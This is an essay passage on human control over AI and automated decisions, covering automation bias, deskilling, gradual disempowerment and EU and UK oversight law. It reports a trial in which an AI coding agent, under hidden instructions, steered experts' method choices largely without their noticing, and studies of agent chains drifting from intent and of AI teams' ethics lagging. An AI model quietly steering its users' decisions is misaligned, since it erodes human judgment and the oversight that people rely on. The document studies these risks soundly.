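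These experiments cannot show whether AI advice helps on balance, because the advice was always wrong. They do point to a danger for the agency, because a reviewer's version of "I don't know" is to hold the case and ask for more information, which is what the claimant with a child in the hospital needs.

### The trial with a coin flip

Many decisions have no single correct answer, which makes automation bias harder to detect. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested this assumption in a randomized trial. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the agent they studied.

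Fifty analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent, for about an hour. All had experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what a program causes. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend a farm advisory service to all its members or discontinue it. The board would extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

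Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a Chinese account, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), gives the results for each.

| Question | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
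| How to weight farms | All equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change over time, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |

For each analyst and question, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Under hidden instructions, the agent had to argue for that option as well as it honestly could, without lying or concealing unfavorable results. It could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

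Overall, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The 86% includes analysts who would have picked that option anyway. To account for them, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it with how often they chose it when the agent favored the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 60 to 83). The two results are consistent, because if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts' own preferences matched its choice in half of the other 28%, they would agree with it 86% of the time.

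Analysts often gave way to the agent even when they already had an opinion. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its view, the analyst switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave way when the agent objected to two parts of it. More often, the agent gave its view first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

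Afterward the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they simply went along with it. Those who had followed it on all four questions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and the others at 73, so an agency would learn little by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

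The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and statistically uncertain. Of the analysts whose agent favored extending the service, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent's view had no effect. By this stage, though, an analyst whose estimate fell well below 3% had little left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on method alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

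Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of ordinary Claude Code use and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The trial makes this finding less reassuring, because decisions about how to do the analysis largely determined what the analysts recommended.

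The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and its analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less insistently. But when they ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it strongly favoured certain options without being told to. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

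Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake either. Only three of the 50 analysts who used it made a serious error of method or coding, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI, and their median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The comparison is weak because the 11 selected themselves, but it is consistent with evidence that formulas have been more accurate than experts. People can still lose control if thousands of analysts use an agent with the same preferences, because they will appear to reach the same view independently, and a reviewer who checks their work for errors will find nothing wrong.

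### Losing the skill to step in

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When a machine handles the routine work, people are left with the rare, difficult cases but lose the practice that would prepare them.

There is some evidence from medicine that people may lose skills when they work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

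Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that good oversight requires knowledge of the subject, attention, and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. Using agents weakens all three, because the user does less of the work and spends more time approving it. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge at all. Designers make the problem worse by measuring success as speed and completed tasks, and by leaving users to "double-check" the results without giving them a practical way to do it.

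Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user less attentive. This loop is a prediction; they cite studies in which people prefer agreeable models, but no case in which tired reviewers changed an agent through training.

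They suggest that reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's. Managers could plant known errors to see who catches them, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the task without AI. Nobody whose targets depend on approving the agent's work should approve it.

Such measures take time, which the benefits agency was trying to save. If reviewers decided 5% of cases from scratch, at 20 minutes each, those 10,000 cases would take about 3,333 hours. Ten reviewers could do this and still have four minutes for each remaining case. Two reviewers have only 3,200 hours a year between them, so they could not finish even the practice cases.

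Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a plan is under way. The second is that better explanations and logs might solve the problem. Their reply is that these help only users with the attention and knowledge to use them. The third is that agents might become so well aligned with people's wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents trained on users' ratings inherit the users' lapses. Their reply on adaptation seems the weakest, because some users do appear to adapt.

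According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, report on 20 professionals who did the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result.

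Interface design can also help people keep control. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that follows its users' preferences may remove those designs.

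This evidence shows that experience, incentives and some friction can keep people thinking during a task, which counts against the view that attention inevitably fades. But they may not preserve a skill over years of delegation, and the Polish doctors' results are a reason for concern.

### Agents that delegate to agents

An AI agent can delegate parts of its task to other agents, which may delegate them again. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from research on organizations, the "zone of indifference," for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI system, that zone includes nearly anything its safety training does not forbid. A small misunderstanding at the top of a chain of such agents can therefore reach the bottom without any agent checking it.

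For example, the head of the benefits agency might ask an AI agent to reduce overpayments this quarter. That agent tells a second agent to find the claimants most likely to be overpaid, and the second picks those with irregular earnings. A third sends them requests for documents with a seven-day deadline, and a fourth suspends anyone who misses it. Each step is a reasonable reading of the instruction before it, but no official decided to suspend casual workers for missing a seven-day deadline.

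Even reliable agents can drift from the original intention as they hand a task on. If each handover preserved that intention 95% of the time, independently of the others, five handovers would preserve it about 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question an ambiguous request or refer it to a person, even when the request breaks no rule, although every referral takes some of the reviewers' time.

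Some early evidence suggests that dividing work among AI agents leads to less ethical behavior. Anthropic's simulated organizations of AI agents improved their business scores but fell behind on ethics across 12 consulting and software tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). Real companies may divide work differently or check it more closely.

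### Reversibility and dependence

People need less control in advance over a decision that they can undo, and most of what agents now do seems to be reversible. The software company Cosmic, reporting Anthropic's research, says that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls, the actions they take through other software, appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

A share of 0.8% is still eight in every thousand actions, and someone who is "in the loop" may be approving requests without reading them. Classifying single actions can also mislead, because whether people can undo a decision often depends on how soon they try. An official can restore a suspended payment in a few minutes and pay the arrears, but if the claimant has lost her home in the meantime, the arrears will not get it back. An agency that relies on reversing its mistakes must find them before they cause harm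 it can't undo.

The decision to delegate can become hard to reverse. At 20 minutes a case, deciding all 200,000 cases by hand would take about 42 caseworkers. Suppose the agency now has two reviewers and discovers a fault serious enough to switch the algorithm off for four weeks. About 15,400 cases would arrive in that time, and the reviewers could decide roughly 740 of them. The head of the agency would still have the legal authority to stop the system, but doing so would leave more than 14,000 people waiting.

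Hiring 40 caseworkers would solve this, but training them takes time, and the people who could have trained them may have left. The agency might reasonably keep the faulty algorithm running while it looks for a repair. Its dependence on the algorithm has reduced its control, even though it can still switch the algorithm off. Keeping a larger staff, a simpler backup procedure or a second supplier would make it easier to stop using the algorithm, but each costs money every year and seems wasteful until something goes wrong.

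### Meaningful human control

A person can take part in every case and still control very little, so the number of people involved is a poor test of control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), proposes a more demanding test. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people wanted such control but didn't agree on what it was. The paper adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do when their action comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

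Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to watch each decision. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for the system's effects.

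Suppose the agency believes that a child's medical emergency excuses a missed appointment, but the form has no place to record one. The algorithm will suspend the claimant whether or not her child is in the hospital, so it fails the tracking condition. Ten reviewers who read the notes and can reverse the suspension might fix this, because the condition applies to the people and software together. Two reviewers with 58 seconds a case probably could not. An algorithm with no reviewers could do better on tracking if it took account of the hospital letter and referred doubtful cases to an official.

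A system can fail to track human reasons even when people are involved in its decisions. In Australia's system for cancelling payments, an official judged every excuse, but the computer did not allow for the leniency that Parliament had permitted in 2022.

To meet the tracing condition, the agency has to find one suitable person, and it cannot combine the knowledge of several. The hurried reviewer knows that people may blame her but probably does not understand the algorithm, and putting her name on the decision risks making her a moral crumple zone. An engineer at the supplier may understand the algorithm but know little about what a suspension does to a family. The head of the agency may know neither the software nor the cases. The agency could meet the condition by giving a named official training, test results and the authority to suspend the system, and by making clear that the official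 answers for its effects.

One difficulty with the account is deciding whose reasons are relevant. Managers may want to save money, legislators may want leniency toward parents, and claimants have reasons that neither group considered. A system could track the managers' wishes perfectly and still treat claimants badly. An agency can use Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions to check whether people control a system, but it also needs a view about what claimants are owed before it can say that the control is adequate.

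### Gradual disempowerment

If an agency regrets delegating decisions to an algorithm, it can hire caseworkers from other agencies, unless they have all delegated too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies, arguing that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

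Voting and consumer choice are part of why these institutions serve people as well as they do, but Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that institutions also need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people bargaining power, since workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, institutions can manage without these people, who then lose that power along with their jobs.

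Competition makes it hard to hold back from delegating decisions to AI. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in another. For instance, companies that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to change labor law, while AI-produced media alter what voters regard as normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, which they count as an existential risk.

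One objection is that people would keep their legal rights even if nobody needed their labor. Retired people do no paid work, yet they own shares and vote, and governments try hard to please them. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that these rights have to be enforced, and that the enforcers today are people, who could refuse to help abolish them. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them little say in government. Strong institutions can apparently survive the change, as they did in Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil.

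Others doubt that people would lose control if their AI systems really did what they wanted. Each person could have an assistant that explained what was happening, argued for their interests and helped them organize against it. This objection is serious because the argument assumes very capable AI, which should be good at warning people. But knowing about a collective problem is not always enough to solve it. Every company might prefer that all of them keep human managers, yet still replace its own because it expects its competitors to replace theirs.

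The process could also stop well short of disempowerment. Earlier machines replaced a great deal of human labor while wages rose and voting rights expanded, and governments have restricted profitable technologies before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines left people with other work that only they could do, while AI might eventually leave none. Their case therefore depends on how completely AI replaces people. There is considerable historical evidence that being needed gives people influence, but the claim that they would lose it permanently is much more speculative. A society that noticed the problem early could still tax AI, regulate it or stop using it, as long as enough people still knew how to do the work.

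## Does a legal right to human intervention restore control?

Several legal systems try to keep people involved in important decisions. European Union law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and from December 2027 it will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The United Kingdom now allows most automated decisions but lets the people affected ask for a human to step in. These laws can guarantee that a person takes part, but the evidence on whether that person improves the decision is discouraging.

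### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending someone's benefits has such an effect. An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

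A benefits agency would normally rely on a national law. Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the EU Court of Justice has said those safeguards must include at least the same rights. The claimant whose child was in the hospital could therefore ask for a person to look at her case, though possibly only after the algorithm had stopped her payment.

The word "solely" seems to let an organization easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. In December 2023 the Court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court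 that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried that people would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

After this ruling, what looks like advice from an algorithm may legally count as its decision. But the Court did not define "strongly," and how often people follow an algorithm is a poor guide to how carefully they check it. The benefits agency's algorithm is right in 94% of cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 94% of the time, not much less often than one who approved everything unread. A court therefore has to examine what the reviewers actually do, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in April 2023 when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud.

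In a second ruling, from February 2025, the Court considered what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. An explanation of how her data were used could show the claimant that the algorithm had never considered the hospital letter, which would give her something specific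 to contest.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position. The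 original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

While the GDPR mainly regulates the organization that makes a decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how developers build the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When an organization uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities.

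Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which leaves much open to interpretation. The two reviewers with 58 seconds a case could have an override button, a training certificate and a warning about automation bias. An inspector might well decide that their oversight was not effective, but would have to base that decision on the articles' general wording.

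The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

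Older systems have longer to comply. If a benefits agency starts using an algorithm in November 2027, it and the supplier will have until August 2, 2030, to comply. A private lender whose system is already in use when the rules start to apply need not comply until someone significantly changes the design. This gives both the agency and the lender a reason to buy early and then leave the system alone, which could leave faults uncorrected.

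### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced Article 22. The *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, confirms that most of the act's remaining data protection provisions came into force on February 5, 2026. One of them, section 80, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* explains. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards." The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

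An organization may now automate most significant decisions without first finding an exception, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Mondaq notes that the old restriction survives mainly for significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, which includes sensitive information such as health, ethnicity and religion. This stricter rule applies if the benefits agency's algorithm uses the hospital letter, so the agency then needs a specific legal ground to leave people out of the decision. The agency has more freedom to automate if the algorithm leaves out the letter, even though the claimant gets a worse decision.

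The new law also defines a decision as automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*. This is a better test than whether a human was involved at all, but the law's scope now depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted, as it previously depended on "solely". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The ICO also consulted on draft guidance until May 29, 2026, as Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* reports.

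### Weapons

Governments have been slower to agree on human control over weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included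 this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's broader account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Neither version distinguishes between choosing a target and having a few seconds to veto one.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do. People follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and struggle to judge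 an algorithm's accuracy. Requiring their involvement to be meaningful does little to fix these problems if nobody knows how to make it so.

His second argument is that the policies legitimize flawed algorithms. A legislature that would never let a dubious risk score determine who goes to prison may accept one that only informs a judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. If judges cannot correct for those limits, the safeguard leads courts to accept a tool that is still unsafe. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake when a decision goes wrong.

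The second argument depends heavily on the first. If reviewers usually caught an algorithm's mistakes, relying on them would be sensible and the reassurance would not be false. Green's claim that agencies adopt worse algorithms because a human check is available is also hard to test, because we would need to know what they would have done without that check. The claim is plausible, though, and people who work on compliance recognize the attitude. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea."

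### When people overrule algorithms

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from bail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation after seeing it. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in the earlier bail study, they used differences between judges to compensate for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

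The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events. So exceptions like Meehl's broken leg do occur in court, but most judges also see them where there are none. The study measures success by defendants' misconduct, and a judge may have other reasons for releasing someone, but overrides that predict misconduct no better than chance need some other justification.

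An agency could use this finding by letting only its best reviewers override the algorithm. To identify them, it would have to record every override and check later which were right. Seniority and confidence are unlikely to be good substitutes for this record, and the AI Act's general competence requirement does not oblige an agency to keep one.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers a much wider range of tasks. It pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two usually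 improved results when people were better than the AI, but usually worsened them when the AI was better.

The benefits agency's algorithm makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, so adding reviewers could make the results worse. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an algorithm usually did better than people working alone. An agency that adds reviewers to a good algorithm may therefore be somewhat less accurate than the algorithm alone, but still much more accurate than it was with caseworkers alone. The experiments also predate today's AI agents, and an average over such different tasks is only a starting point for judging any one of them.

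Newer work suggests that how much human review helps depends a lot on which cases people get. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which participants checked whether statements were true. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide where it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases had almost no added benefit.

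A large Swedish trial of breast screening supports the same conclusion. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans and one read the rest. Radiologists in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with ordinary screening, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. The software also marked suspicious areas, so better allocation of readings may not explain the whole improvement, and the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. Even so, it is a good example of people and software doing better together on a decision with serious consequences.

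### How good do reviewers have to be?

Both hurried and more cautious reviewers can add more mistakes than they remove. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers check all 200,000 decisions, correcting 30% of the 12,000 wrong ones and mistakenly overturning 2% of the 188,000 right ones. They correct 3,600 mistakes but make 3,760 new ones, so the total rises from 12,000 to 12,160.

These reviewers are 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but there are so many more right decisions that the reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and f the share of right decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if ce is greater than f(1 − e), or equivalently if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With an error rate of 6%, the reviewers have to be more than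 15.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, which means that more than half of their overrides must be correct. Here 3,600 of the 7,360 overrides are correct, or 49%.

A small improvement in the reviewers' skill would reverse the result. If they still overturned 2% of right decisions, they would need to catch just over 31.3% of wrong ones. If they still caught 30% of wrong decisions, they would need to overturn fewer than about 1.9% of right ones. Reviewing only selected cases would also reverse the result. For example, they could review only suspended payments if the algorithm suspended 30,000, 6,000 of them wrongly, and its other 6,000 mistakes were payments it should have stopped. Or they could review only doubtful cases if the algorithm could pick out 40,000 that contained 8,000 of its 12,000 mistakes.

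| Reviewers and cases | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Mistakes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch 30%, overturn 2%, all cases | 3,600 | 3,760 | 12,160 |
| Catch 40%, overturn 2%, all cases | 4,800 | 3,760 | 10,960 |
| Catch 30%, overturn 1%, all cases | 3,600 | 1,880 | 10,280 |
| Catch 30%, overturn 2%, suspensions only | 1,800 | 480 | 10,680 |
| Catch 30%, overturn 2%, doubtful cases only | 2,400 | 640 | 10,240 |

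The reviewers in the last two rows are as skilled as those in the first, but they do better because one in five of the decisions they see is wrong, instead of about one in 17. Ten reviewers would also have more time, with 32 minutes for each suspension or 24 for each doubtful case, compared with 4.8 minutes if they had to check everything. Either is enough for a careful review, which takes 20 minutes, so they would probably catch more than 30%.

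The doubtful cases may also be harder for people, in which case the last row is too optimistic. Reviewing only doubtful cases also misses the mistakes that the algorithm makes with high confidence. If it has learned to treat irregular earnings as a sign of a broken rule, it may have high confidence in its decisions on all 3,000 claimants it gets wrong every time. The agency would need to check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions to find these mistakes.

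A more accurate algorithm also raises the standard that reviewers have to meet. If its error rate fell to 3%, they would have to be more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The original reviewers would correct 1,800 mistakes and add 3,880, raising the total from 6,000 to 8,080. An agency that improves its software but keeps the same review process could easily turn a helpful check into a harmful one.

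These calculations count every mistake equally. If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, reviewing suspensions looks even better, because the reviewers would prevent 1,800 wrongful suspensions and cause 480 wrongful payments.

### Review on request

Under the GDPR's exceptions and the new British rules, claimants can trigger some of the reviews by asking for them. Suppose 40% of the 6,000 people whose payments the algorithm wrongly suspended ask for human review, and 10% of the 24,000 whose payments it rightly suspended do too. The agency gets 4,800 requests, half of them justified. One full-time reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each request. Even a reviewer who caught only 30% of the mistakes would restore 720 payments correctly and 48 wrongly.

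A right to ask for review takes few resources and is very likely to reduce mistakes. But it does not help the 3,600 wrongly suspended people who never ask, many of whom may well be ill, unable to read the language of the letter, or resigned to getting nothing from the agency. For the claimant with a child in the hospital, the right helps only if she learns of it in time and the reviewer has the power to accept an excuse that the form left out.

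On statistical grounds, a good algorithm should decide the clear cases alone, so that people have time for the others. In European law, Article 22 prohibits this unless an exception applies. An agency without an exception has to involve a person in every significant decision, including the 188,000 that are already right. The British rules let an agency assign its reviewers to the cases where they are useful, but they also let it save the money and keep only enough staff to answer requests for human intervention.

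### Overseers with only one option

Blocking bad options can also improve reviewers' accuracy. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty, for instance in bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI grayed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. The remaining actions included the right one in every video except the last, in which the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

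Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly, so people could lose most of their options and feel as responsible as before, provided they still had a choice.

The one-action group was also the only group that made better decisions, because the only action left was the right one and participants just had to click on it. Removing two or four bad options did not measurably improve accuracy, so the support system helped only when it left participants no other action to choose. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that offering one should not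 satisfy rules such as the AI Act.

The experiment is a limited guide to real oversight. Its participants were not drone operators, and the crashes harmed nobody. It is also unclear whether the number of available actions affected how much participants blamed the machine. According to the abstract, judgments about the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section gives a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. People can also feel less responsible without being less responsible, but the participants with one action seem to have judged their position correctly, since they could not have prevented the last crash. The other groups could not have prevented it either, yet they felt more responsible for it.

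The benefits agency could create the same position by accident. Suppose that when the algorithm is confident, the reviewer's screen has an active "confirm" button and a grayed-out "hold and request information" button. She can still refuse to click, but then the case stays in her queue and she falls behind on her targets. If she confirms, her name goes on the suspension. A human has formally approved every decision, but her actual role is to take the blame.

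### Making the agency prove it

Green proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that this kind of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

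To meet the second requirement, the benefits agency would have to test its reviewers before relying on them. In a trial with 1,000 ordinary files, the algorithm would have made only about 60 mistakes, and the estimate of how many the reviewers catch could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. With 400 mistakes, the margin would fall to between four and five points, but planting that many in a small trial would make the reviewers more alert than usual. The agency would therefore need a larger or longer trial, preferably hidden among the normal work. It would also have to pay experienced people to investigate each file properly and establish the right answer.

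The cost of such a trial is not a very strong objection to Green's proposal when a system will decide 200,000 cases a year. A better objection is that public approval may be no more reliable than a tired reviewer's. Legislators have little time and little statistical training, and they may favor an algorithm because it saves money or treats unpopular people harshly. Their approval can also legitimize a bad system, perhaps more effectively than a reviewer's signature does.

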